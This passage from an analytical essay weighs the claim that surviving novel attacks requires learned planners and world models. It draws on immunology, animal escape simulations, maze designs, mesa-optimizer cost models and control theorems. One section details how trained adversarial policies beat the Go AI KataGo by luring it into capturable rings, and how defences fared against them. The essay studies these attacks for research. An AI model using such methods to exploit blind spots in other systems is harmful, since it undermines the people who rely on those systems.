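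Jermyn's replies on the pathogen and the script show that a system with fixed responses will eventually lose to an opponent that adapts, so it has to adapt too if it is to survive. But the immune system, his own example of an adapting opponent, adapts without planning.

### The adaptive immune system

Vertebrates usually survive viruses and bacteria that neither they nor their ancestors have encountered, in large part because of B cells. Each of these white blood cells carries one kind of receptor on its surface. A developing B cell assembles its receptor genes largely at random from a stock of segments, so a genome with about 20,000 protein-coding genes can produce many billions of different receptors. The body then removes or silences many of the cells whose receptors bind strongly to its own molecules.

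When a new virus arrives, a few of the remaining cells happen to bind it. With help from other immune cells, they multiply, and the receptor genes of some of their descendants mutate roughly a million times faster than normal. The cells that bind the virus better take up more of it and receive more of the signals they need to survive. After several rounds of this, the body makes antibodies (released copies of the receptor) that bind much more tightly than the first ones. Some of the successful cells live for years, so the body can reuse that response if the same virus returns. Macfarlane Burnet proposed the central idea, clonal selection, in 1957.

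This process is a search even by Sourbut's strict definition, because it generates proposals and weighs them. It is the "babble and prune" that Wentworth considers hopeless when solutions are rare. It works for the immune system because an enormous number of trials run at once, a failed trial loses only one cell, and a cell whose receptor binds slightly better is slightly more likely to survive, much as each correct flip warms the room in the example of the ten switches.

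The process also comes close to Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search. It takes a molecule from a very wide class as input and produces an antibody that binds it. Doctors retarget the process whenever they give a vaccine. But it lacks a world model, because no part of the immune system predicts how well a mutated receptor will bind. Instead, the cell makes the receptor, and the result depends on its contact with the actual virus.

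The body removes immune cells that bind to its own molecules, so the surviving receptors carry information about which molecules to spare. A defender of the claim could call this a model of the body, but it doesn't predict the consequences of an action. For example, many people's immune systems attack pollen, and the resulting inflammation does more harm than the pollen would have.

A better reply is that this kind of novelty is narrow. The attacks can vary endlessly, but each must present some molecule that a receptor can bind. The immune system can't protect against hunger or a falling tree. Even some pathogens evade it. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness repeatedly changes its surface coat, and HIV mutates quickly and destroys the helper cells that coordinate the response. The immune system also acts at close range, on things that touch its cells, whereas Wentworth's conjecture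 concerns distant outcomes. Building random machines and multiplying the ones that slightly reduced the sunshade's effect would be a hopeless way to defend the besieged room.

The immune system therefore shows that surviving novel attacks does not always require planning. It does not show whether planning is required when attacks can take any form, each trial takes substantial resources, and the outcome comes much later.

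### Prey that plan and prey that repeat themselves

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) compared planning with habit in simulated chases to investigate why land animals seem to plan more than fish do. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024), a review that covers the same question, notes that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, and that fish have extremely fast escape reflexes. Even when an attacker is new to it, a fish has no time to plan. Animals on land can see at least a hundred times further.

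In the simulation, a prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least fourteen moves away. A predator started at a random position, chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. It was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. The planning prey used a tree search to simulate up to 5,000 future states before every move, enough to cover all the possibilities about six moves ahead. The habit-driven prey replayed complete sequences of moves that had previously brought a planning prey to safety, choosing the more rewarding ones more often. Once it started a sequence, it never deviated from it, wherever the predator went.

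In open, water-like grids, the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. More planning helped when it could see further, but habit did about as well as the best planning at every range, with no statistically significant difference. The successful routes were nearly all alike and followed the edge of the grid, so the prey had little to plan.

For the land-like version, Mugan and MacIver removed the limit on sight and added obstacles, generating 20 environments at each of ten levels of clutter. Prey that relied on habit again matched prey that planned when there was very little clutter or a lot of it. At intermediate levels, where open and closed areas lay side by side as in a savanna, prey that planned survived significantly more often. They hid behind obstacles and lured the predator the wrong way, and their successful routes varied with what the predator did. When the researchers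 limited the prey's sight to one to five cells in these environments, the planners did no better than habit-driven prey with unrestricted sight.

Planning was also unnecessary for much of the journey. Prey that planned only when entering or crossing a well-connected part of the grid, and used habit elsewhere, survived about as often as prey that always planned.

These results are weaker evidence for Ruthenis than they seem. The habit-driven prey could not react to the predator once it had set off, so part of the planner's advantage came from being able to react. The study did not include a prey that followed a rule such as "keep an obstacle between yourself and the predator", which would react without looking ahead. It also did not include a prey that looked up its moves in a table covering every pair of predator and prey positions. With a visible predator, such a table would need at most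 225 × 225 = 50,625 entries and could play as well as a planner on that one map. The table would be useless on a new map, but a planner could still work there if given the map.

Every prey animal in the study had a complete map, and the planners also had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. Only the course of the chase was new. The simulation therefore shows that planning can cope with new arrangements of familiar things, but it did not test what happens when the model itself is wrong.

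### When planning earns nothing extra

Planning can also fail to help when the world keeps changing, as psychologists found in one of their standard experiments, the *two-step task*. A participant first chooses between two options. Each leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time. In the second stage, the participant chooses between two further options, each with some probability of giving a reward. These probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the best choice may change over time.

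The task separates habit from planning. If someone wins after a rare 30% transition, habit favours repeating the first choice, because it ended in a reward. A planner sees that the other first option is more likely to lead back to the winning second stage, and switches. People's choices show a mixture of both. Researchers had assumed that planners would earn more for their extra effort.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) tested that assumption by simulation. The simulated players mixed the two strategies in proportions from all habit to all planning and played 201 trials each. The simulation ran 1,000 times across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. The relationship between planning and reward was close to zero throughout. Two other versions of the task gave almost the same result, except that planning had a small benefit in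 one of them for players with unusual settings.

To see why, suppose the best option in one second stage pays out 60% of the time and the best in the other 50%. The right first choice wins with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53. Over 201 trials, a player who always chose correctly would win only about eight more times than one who always chose wrongly. A player relying on habit chooses correctly much of the time, so the gain over habit is smaller still.

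Kool and colleagues identified five features of the task that keep the benefit of planning small. The payoffs are too similar, they change too slowly, and the rare transitions send planners to the wrong place. Both strategies make the second choice in the same way, and that choice makes up for many bad first choices. A single win or loss also reveals little about an option's value, so planners' estimates are poor too. When the researchers designed a task without these features, planning earned more, and human participants relied on it more without being told to.

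In the original task, the payoff probabilities changed by about 0.025 per trial, slowly enough for habits to adjust. Faster change increased the benefit of planning, but only up to a point. When payoff probabilities could range from 0 to 100%, the benefit was greatest at a drift of about 0.2 per trial and shrank at faster rates. At those rates, the payoffs were probably too unstable for anyone to learn, so a planner was using outdated information. More novelty therefore does not always increase the benefit of planning. The world has to change quickly enough to make habits obsolete but slowly enough for the planner's model to stay roughly correct.

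### Unfamiliar play in Go

A Go program's model of the game never goes out of date, because the rules are fixed and the program has them exactly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win from a given position, and the search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

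In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level far above the best humans, but human amateurs could beat the attacker.

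The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional practically unbeatable.

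More planning helped KataGo, but not much for the compute it required. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits and to 72% when it used ten million, over 50 games each. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as many as 4,096 and takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the blind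 spot. All three defended programs still lost many games to newly trained attackers, even at 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from earlier attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

In each case the attacker again captured a ring, though its shape and surroundings differed. People hardly notice these differences and can easily defend against all of these attacks. Another attacker used an entirely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games against one defended version at 512 visits.

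Go is a difficult case for Ruthenis because it should suit planning well. The attacks consist of legal moves, and KataGo's model predicts exactly what each move does. But Go is far too large to search to the end, so the planner relies on the network's estimates as a heuristic. Those estimates are badly wrong for rings, which the attacks exploit. One could reply that KataGo is a narrow planner and lacks the ability Helm-Burger asked of a general system, which is to produce a new heuristic when the old one fails. That may be right, and it would explain why humans cope better with far less look-ahead. But it would also mean that a planner and an accurate model are not enough to handle novel attacks.

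More search does sometimes protect the program. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final defender from the nine rounds won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. So even a strong planner can be easy or very hard to beat, depending on how far it has to search to correct a bad estimate.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their repeated rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The defended programs lost because their training had stopped while the attacker's continued. The researchers suggest, among other remedies, a program that keeps updating itself while an opponent is learning to exploit it. This resembles how the immune system works, and it could help whether or not the program plans.

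### Where planning pays

Planning helps most clearly when familiar things appear in an unfamiliar arrangement, as in the savanna-like grids or a maze with a newly built wall shown on the map. A system whose model already covers the parts can work out what the new combination will do. Planning helps most when a wrong choice does serious harm and there is no partial success to guide trial and error, so Ruthenis was right to emphasise fatal failure. Even then, the system needs enough warning to plan, and its estimates must stay reliable for outcomes further ahead than it can search.

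If an attack works through something missing from a planner's world model, the planner cannot extract the missing fact from that model. If the hostile civilisation cooled the room by some unknown physical process, the thermostat would first have to learn how the process worked. A planner might learn faster by choosing informative experiments, but where experiments use few resources and do no harm, random variation and selection can also succeed. Against a sudden attack at close range, a reflex or a thick wall is likely to do better than either method.

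The second step of the argument therefore needs a stronger premise than novelty. The attacks have to be too varied for a simple rule or a shield and too damaging to handle by trial and error, but the system's model must still be able to predict most of them. A long siege by a human civilisation would include many such attacks. A trained network may have faced far fewer, and its designers may have dealt with most of those for it.

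## When planning costs less than stored responses

The third step of the argument is that one shared planner needs less memory and time than many separately stored responses. Whether this is true depends on how varied the system's world is, as a small maze shows with exact numbers.

### Three designs for one maze

In a 5 by 5 maze with thin walls on the borders between cells, the walker can stand on any of the 25 cells. Any cell can be the start and any other the goal, which gives 25 × 24 = 600 pairs. A full table lists the best next move for each pair. There are only four moves, so each entry takes two bits and the whole table takes 150 bytes. The walker finds each move by reading one entry.

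The table must be much larger if the map can change. The maze has 40 borders between cells, each with or without a wall, which gives 2⁴⁰ maps, or about 1.1 trillion. A table covering them all would have about 660 trillion entries and take up 165 terabytes. If a random map, start and goal came up every second, the walker would use any given entry about once every 21 million years.

*Breadth-first search* handles every map with one short program. It marks all the cells one step from the start, then all the cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It never visits a cell twice, so a query takes at most 25 visits, and it always finds a shortest route. The table is still the better design for a map that never changes, because 25 searches, one outward from each goal, fill in all 600 entries, and each move then takes a single lookup. But one new wall can make many entries wrong.

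A heuristic can need even less. For example, a walker can step to any open neighbour that would be nearer the goal if there were no walls. This rule stores nothing and always works on an empty map. But in the maze used earlier to run A*, it cannot get from S to X. The walker goes either up to a2 or right to c3, and from both places every open neighbour is further from the goal.

Another rule is to take the rightmost exit from every cell and turn back only at dead ends. If the maze has no loops and every cell connects to every other, the walker always reaches the goal, because it goes along each of the 24 passages once in each direction before repeating the tour. There are 557,568,000 such maps, so the rule replaces about 335 billion table entries. But these are only about one in 2,000 of all maps, and the rule can fail on a map with a loop. In the earlier maze, a walker that sets out upwards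 from e5 circles the outer corridor for ever and never enters the dead end at c3.

| Design | What it stores | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table for all maps | 165 terabytes | One reading per move | Shortest route on every map |
| Rightmost exit | The direction the walker faces | A look at the exits for each move | Up to 47 moves on loop-free maps, where a shortest route never exceeds 24 |
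| Breadth-first search | A short program, the 40-bit map and notes on 25 cells | Up to 25 visits per route | Shortest route on every map |

The search needs a correct map, whereas the rightmost-exit rule needs no map at all.

### Worlds too large to search

Search does well here because the walker can be in only 25 places. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts, like the doors added to the earlier maze, can have 2¹⁰⁰ states. Breadth-first search may have to visit most of them, which could take about 40 trillion years at a billion states a second. A table with an entry for every state would also be impractical.

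The remaining option is to use heuristics. If the facts are independent, the system can correct them one at a time, as with the ten heating switches. If they interact, a search can still succeed, provided its heuristics let it skip almost all of the states.

AI researchers argued over this trade-off in the late 1980s. Marcel Schoppers had proposed *universal plans*, which assign an action to every possible state, so the system never works out a sequence of moves. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the table of actions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if one ignores the work of preparing it. For example, with 50 yes-or-no facts and four actions, there are 4 to the power 2⁵⁰ ways to assign actions to states. A memory of *B* bits can distinguish only 2ᴮ of them, so most assignments take about 2⁵¹ bits (281 terabytes) under any encoding.

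Useful assignments are far from typical, though, because they reflect regularities in the domain. David Chapman replied to Ginsberg in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a reactive system. It efficiently solved the fruitcake problem, a block-stacking task that Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal plans.

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) gives a more exact limit. No universal plan can be small, fast and complete in every domain, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Small and fast mean that the plan's size and running time are polynomial in the size of the problem, and complete means that the system reaches the goal whenever that is possible. Completeness becomes trivial if either of the other two requirements is dropped, because a system with unlimited memory can use a full table and one with unlimited time can plan afresh before every move.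 A shortage of memory therefore favours planning only if the system has time to plan.

Even a finished plan can be too long to store move by move, as with the row of switches that counts upwards in binary. But that plan compresses well. To turn on *k* switches, turn on the first *k* − 1, then switch *k* (which turns the others off), then the first *k* − 1 again. Thirty short lines describe the whole plan for 30 switches. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2012) proves that not every long plan can be compressed this well.

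### Splitting the effort between training and planning

The table for the maze needed far more stored responses when the number of possible maps grew from one to a trillion. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) present a simple model of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A selection process can find good actions in advance and build them into a system, or it can produce a system that finds them itself when it needs them. They call the second kind of system a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

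The model measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining policies. Ten bits, for example, pick out one policy in 1,024. Suppose an environment comes in *N* versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that training supplies *P* bits in total. A system that can perform *x* bits of optimisation at run time costs *f*(*x*) bits of training to produce. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning, which training has to spread over all *N* versions. The system's own *x* bits need no spreading, because it only searches for a policy in the version it is in. The total for each version is therefore

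(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

This is greatest where its slope is zero, which gives *f*′(*x*) = *N*. Training should keep improving the optimiser until one more bit of run-time optimisation takes *N* bits of training. At that point, *N* bits of tuning would also add one bit to every version.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify *f*. As an example, let *f*(*x*) = e^(*x*/10) − 1, so that each further bit of run-time optimisation takes more training than the last. Equivalently, *c* bits of training produce 10 ln(1 + *c*) bits of run-time optimisation. The condition becomes e^(*x*/10) = 10*N*, and the best number of training bits to use on the optimiser is 10*N* − 1. With *P* = 1,000, the results are as follows.

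| Versions *N* | Training bits spent on the optimiser | Run-time bits *x* | Tuning bits per version | Total per version | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 23.0 | 991.0 | 1,014.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99 | 46.1 | 90.1 | 136.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 999 | 69.1 | 0.01 | 69.1 | 10 |

The optimiser hardly matters when there is only one version, but with a hundred it takes almost the whole budget and delivers about seven times as much optimisation as tuning alone. Even the best design still gets far less optimisation per version with a hundred versions than with one.

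In this example, the first few bits of run-time optimisation use very little of the 1,000-bit budget, but a real planner may be useless until most of it is in place. If including any optimiser requires an extra 500 bits, tuning alone is better up to *N* = 12. At *N* = 13, the best design includes an optimiser that takes up 629 of the 1,000 bits. A gradual increase in variety could therefore produce an abrupt change in design when optimisers have a large fixed overhead.

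### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is time, because it accounts for building the optimiser but not for running it. Blind trial and error has to examine about 2ˣ candidates to achieve *x* bits of optimisation. At a billion candidates a second, the optimiser in the first row of the table takes about a hundredth of a second, the one in the second row about 20 hours, and the one in the third row about 20,000 years.

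Good heuristics can cut this time enormously, but supplying them requires more training. Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power caps *x*, and they expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance.

A penalty on the length of the program should do the reverse. In their example, a system has to output a route through one long, complicated maze. Listing the turns may take more space than a program that solves any maze, so a selection process that favours short programs might find the general solver even though it has only used one maze. But a route through the 5 by 5 maze takes at most 48 bits, and no useful search program is that short. A route past 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, and a search program could well be shorter if the system can see the map and does not have to store it.

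The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that every version needs a completely different policy. The rightmost-exit rule works on more than half a billion maps, so for this purpose they count as one version. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of *N* is vague, since environments can share their broad features and differ in the details, or the other way round. They point out that tic-tac-toe has many positions but simple rules for perfect play.

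Finally, the model assumes that an optimiser's cost barely depends on *N*, because the same general method works in every environment. That is doubtful for any planner fast enough to use. For example, finding the longest route through a network is NP-hard in general, but easy if all the connections are one-way and never form a loop. A planner has to contain some knowledge of that structure to benefit from it. If each new environment requires new knowledge, the planner's cost also rises with variety, and its advantage over tuning shrinks.

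### One planner for many heuristics

Ruthenis makes a similar argument about the parts of a single system. In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, a heuristic checks whether some part of the world model is as it should be and, if not, produces actions. These actions may be fixed, looked up in a table, calculated from the model, or found by a *planning loop*, which searches the model for actions that would bring about the desired condition. If one such loop can search the whole model, Ruthenis sees every reason to connect all the heuristics to it, "to minimize memory expenditure".

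Whether a shared planner saves bits depends on the sizes involved. Suppose a specialised planner takes 2,000 bits, a general one takes 20,000, and connecting each heuristic to the general one takes 100. With ten heuristics, separate planners take 20,000 bits and a shared one takes 21,000. With eleven, separate planners take 22,000 bits and a shared one takes 21,100, and each additional heuristic increases the saving by 1,900 bits.

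Connecting heuristics to a shared planner may not stay that simple. The besieged thermostat's heuristics for fuel, pumps and besiegers would all have to encode their goals in one format, and the planner would have to handle every part of the model those goals refer to. Separate planners can also be faster, because each can exploit the structure of its own subject and they can run in parallel. Ruthenis allows for planning loops that cover only part of the model, such as a grandmaster's model of chess. If every heuristic kept its own search, the most advanced one might gradually take over the others' work, though Ruthenis thinks this relatively unlikely.

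*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, another post by Ruthenis, describes how a system might come to need such a planner. In limited domains, heuristics can be "glorified lookup tables" covering every possible state. For example, if the height of a character's jump varies between levels of a platform game, a system playing the game can measure the height and adjust its timing by a fixed formula. But in some levels, jumping might also fire a weapon. The character must then avoid jumping near fragile vases, and must attack enemies only where there are no spikes overhead. When many abilities combine in this way, the system cannot memorise an adjustment for every combination, and Ruthenis concludes that it needs some internal process of optimisation.

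Twenty abilities that are each present or absent give 1,048,576 combinations, but 190 stored corrections are enough if the abilities interact only in pairs. The argument therefore depends on interactions among many abilities at once, which games and other environments may not have. Ruthenis's first optimiser improves its heuristics by experimenting in the level itself, so it is not a planner. It starts to work out the results in advance only because experiments can destroy something valuable. Ruthenis calls the account highly speculative and expects much of it to be wrong.

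A similar argument applies to world models. People model atoms, animals and governments with quite different rules, because one detailed model of everything would take far too much computation. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* argues that a system with many such models saves computation by having one general way to build and use them. The saving again depends on how much the models have in common. A planner that moves a piece on a board and one that negotiates with a besieger may share little beyond predicting outcomes, comparing them and choosing an action.

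### Ruling out a lookup table

Program size can also be evidence of how a system works. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), a post written during Alex Altair's agent foundations fellowship, derives the smallest possible size of a lookup table that reproduces a system's tested behaviour. If the program is smaller than that, it must produce the behaviour some other way.

The post counts as a lookup table any program that stores a representation of each input and output and searches through them, even in compressed form. Suppose the table has *m* cells in total, half for inputs and half for outputs, and the *i*-th distinct entry appears *n*ᵢ times. The best code gives short codewords to common entries, with a length of log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ) bits for each. The table therefore takes at least

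*L* = Σ *n*ᵢ log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ)

bits, before counting the code that searches and decodes it.

In the post's example, a black box holds a one-million-bit program and appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any input. If every input and output is different, the formula reduces to *m* log₂ *m*, which reaches one million at about 63,000 cells. Correct answers to about 31,500 inputs therefore rule out a lookup table, but they do not prove that the program would be right on other inputs.

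The definition doesn't cover a plain array, which stores only the outputs, in a fixed order, and uses each entry's position to represent the input. The 600-entry maze table is such an array and takes 1,200 bits. If it also stored the inputs, and used all four moves equally often, the formula would require nearly 8,000 bits. The general point still holds, because an array also grows with the number of queries it covers unless its entries follow a pattern. A 10,000-bit maze solver that chose correctly in a million varied cases would not be an array of separate moves.

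Commenters raised the larger difficulty that tables and algorithms lie on a spectrum. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a ten-row table. One commenter asked about a program that can check answers but not calculate them, so it tries every possibility in turn. That program searches, but the size test cannot distinguish it from one that calculates the answer directly. The rightmost-exit rule passes the test as easily as breadth-first search does. The post fairly calls its result a very weak selection theorem, since a small system that responds correctly in a wide range of cases must be using some regularity, but that may be a simple rule.

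### Small networks for planning problems

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) work out how large a network has to be for several standard planning problems. Their networks take in the current state and a goal and output the next action. A *relational* network applies the same weights to every object or group of objects, so it can accept a problem with 10 blocks or with 50. Its *depth* is its number of layers, and its *breadth* is the size of the largest group of objects it processes together.

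The analysis works backwards from the goal. In Blocks World, to clear block B when block A is on top of it, a robot hand has to lift A, which requires that A be clear and the hand empty. Each requirement becomes a subgoal, and the solver achieves them in a fixed order. Sometimes it has to protect an earlier subgoal while working on a later one, such as keeping A clear while emptying the hand. The largest number of subgoals it must protect at once determines the breadth the network needs.

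| Problem | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper (carrying objects between directly connected rooms) | Constant | Constant |
| Blocks World | Constant | Grows with the number of blocks |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | Constant | Grows with the size of the map |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a warehouse) | Grows | Grows |

These results apply to goals with a single condition. Sokoban is harder because several boxes may block the way, and no simple rule determines which to move first. Mao and colleagues expect similar difficulty whenever resources such as free space are scarce.

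They also trained networks on problems with 10 objects or fewer and tested them on problems with up to 50. In one task, the network had to choose three matching objects in sequence, which takes two steps of backward reasoning. A one-layer network succeeded 20% of the time with 10 objects and never with 50, while a two-layer network always succeeded. In a simple delivery task, a three-layer network's success rate fell from 100% with 10 cities to 23% with 50. A network that gained layers as the map grew always succeeded.

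In Blocks World, both kinds of network always cleared the chosen block, because dropping random blocks onto the table eventually clears it. But with 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 moves on average and the deeper one took 3.5. A heuristic may therefore be good enough if extra moves do little harm, but too wasteful if they use up fuel or give an opponent time.

The right description of a problem can remove the need for depth. To clear block A, the solver normally works upwards through the pile one block at a time. If the input already records which blocks are anywhere above A, the solver only needs a rule to pick up the block that is above A and has nothing on it. Mazes without loops have a similar shortcut, because always taking the rightmost turn puts all the passages into a single sequence.

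This is good evidence that some varied problems need no search, but a fixed network can also be a planner. One of the constructions by Mao and colleagues turns a backward search into a network in which each layer carries out one more step of the search, so the network plans even though it chooses each action in a single pass. Only the networks that pick the right subgoal by a simple rule avoid comparing alternatives. The size results are upper bounds, so a smaller network may exist for some of these problems.

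Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, offer theoretical support for Ruthenis. They prove that in a broad class of environments, a small constant-depth circuit can represent the world model (the rules and rewards), but a constant-depth circuit for the optimal *Q-function* must be exponentially large. The optimal Q-function gives the long-run value of each action in each state if the system chooses optimally from then on. In simulated robot tasks, their networks also approximated the rules and rewards more accurately than the Q-function.

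So a model can be much more compact than the values a planner would derive from it. But the restriction to constant depth matters. A constant-depth circuit must be exponentially large in the number of switches to tell whether an odd number of them are on, while a program that checks them one at a time needs to remember only one bit. A system also needs to know only which action is best, which can be far simpler than the action's exact value.

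### The conditions for each design

A full table is best when situations are few, recur often and keep the same right answer. It can also be best when the system has to respond faster than any search could finish. Someone or something still has to fill in the table, and a planner can do that. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguishes reactive plans that cover every situation from those that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. The second kind suits a world with a few common situations and many rare ones, because the system can look up responses to the common ones and plan for the rest.

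Heuristics are better than planning when many situations, however varied, share a feature that shows what to do, such as the exits in a loop-free maze. They are also the only practical choice when the state space is too large to search and the system has no time to look far ahead, although a good heuristic may not exist.

Planning is more efficient than storing responses when the rules of the world are compact, exact situations rarely recur, and no simple feature indicates the right action. The search must also finish in time, which requires good heuristics in a large world. A single shared planner is more efficient than several specialised ones only if the system faces many different problems and can easily describe them in a common form.

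Limited memory therefore rules out full tables in a varied world, but either heuristics or a planner could replace them. The third step also needs problems that simple rules cannot solve but search can solve in the time available. The varied maze, with 1.1 trillion maps but only 25 cells, is such a problem for breadth-first search. With the 100 interacting facts, a planner has to rely so heavily on heuristics that the effort of finding them may matter more than the memory it saves.

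## What the theorems prove about world models and search

The first step of Ruthenis's argument is that a system can keep a distant outcome stable only if it can predict the effects of its actions. Since 1970, researchers have proved several theorems showing that controlling something well requires a model of it. The definition of "model" is different in almost every theorem, and some of the definitions are very weak.

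### The good regulator theorem

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby considered a regulator that sees the state of a system and chooses a response. The state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's *entropy*, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which outcome occurred.

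According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. If a regulator sometimes produced a common outcome and sometimes a rarer one in the same state, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing the common one. If two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without raising the entropy. The result is a fixed mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby called a model of the system.

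However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same response to every state. If a wall blocks all outside disturbances, a heater that never switches on is one of the best regulators, so it would count as a model of those disturbances.

Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021, in which information arrives in two stages and the regulator has to remember something between them. Suppose a morning forecast puts the chance of frost at 10%, 40% or 80%, and in the evening the regulator decides whether to heat the pipes overnight. If heating is worthwhile whenever frost is more likely than not, the regulator only has to remember whether the forecast was above 50%. But if the price of fuel, which it learns in the evening, can lower that threshold to 25%, it has to remember which of the three forecasts it saw.

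If the range of possible evening decisions is wide enough, the memory must preserve every difference in the probabilities that the morning's evidence supports. This is much closer to what people mean by a model. However, the repair has to assume that wide range of decisions, and it does not specify what form the memory takes or how the system uses it to decide.

### The internal model principle

The *internal model principle*, a result from control theory, does concern the controller's internal structure. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in 1976 for linear systems, in which effects add up and are proportional to their causes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* presents it as the formal version, for linear control, of Conant and Ashby's idea.

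Suppose a room loses one degree an hour through a leak, and each hour the heater adds half of the shortfall below 20 degrees. The temperature settles at 18 degrees, where the heater adds exactly the one degree an hour that the room loses. Now suppose the controller also stores a number that grows each hour by a tenth of the shortfall (and shrinks if the room is too warm), and the heater adds this number as well. The number settles only when the shortfall is zero, and it then equals the hourly loss from the leak. If the leak gets worse, the number rises until it matches the new loss.

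The principle applies to a controller that drives the error to zero and keeps doing so after small changes in the properties of the room or the controller. Such a controller must respond to the error and contain a part that can generate the same pattern over time as the disturbance. The stored number does this for a constant leak. If the leak rises and falls every day, the controller needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

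Once the error is zero, it gives the controller no further information, but the controller still has to produce the signal that cancels the disturbance, so it must generate that signal internally. The condition about small changes excludes a controller that measures the disturbance directly and cancels it with a perfectly calibrated response.

This is evidence that good control can require a system to contain a model, though a very modest one. The model covers only the pattern of the disturbance, which in the simplest case is a single number, and the controller never compares alternative actions. The guarantee also fails for disturbances with a new pattern, the kind Ruthenis's argument depends on.

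### How many bits control needs

A controller whose actions do not depend on the system's state (*open-loop* control) can reduce the system's entropy only up to a limit. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that to go beyond this limit, a controller must observe the system and gain at least one bit of information about its state for each further bit of reduction.

For example, a dial that is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3 has two bits of entropy. The controller can turn it back any number of places, and one place back from 0 is 3.

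| What the controller sees | What it does | Where the dial ends up | Information in the action | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any fixed turn | All four positions equally likely | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether the dial is at 2 or above | Turns it back 2 places if so | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the dial is at 2 or above | Turns it back 1 place if so | 1 half the time, 0 or 2 a quarter each | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
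| The exact position | Turns it back to 0 | Always 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The third row shows that a controller can waste information, but no controller in the table removes more entropy than its information allows. The proof groups the starting states by the action the controller takes. Within a group, the action is the same for every state, so the controller is acting blindly and cannot exceed the blind limit. Any further reduction in entropy comes from the grouping, which lowers the average entropy by exactly the information the action carries about the state.

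If the dial had a reset button, a controller could remove both bits by pressing it, without any information about the dial's setting. A thick wall around the besieged room also works without information. Where the theorem does require information, a sensor can supply it. An ordinary thermostat, for example, gets what it needs from its thermometer and makes no predictions. The theorem also covers only one step of control, and this limit led to a newer calculation.

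*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a system that collects reward over many steps. The environment has *n* states, the system always sees which one it is in, and in each state it can take one of *m* actions. An observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

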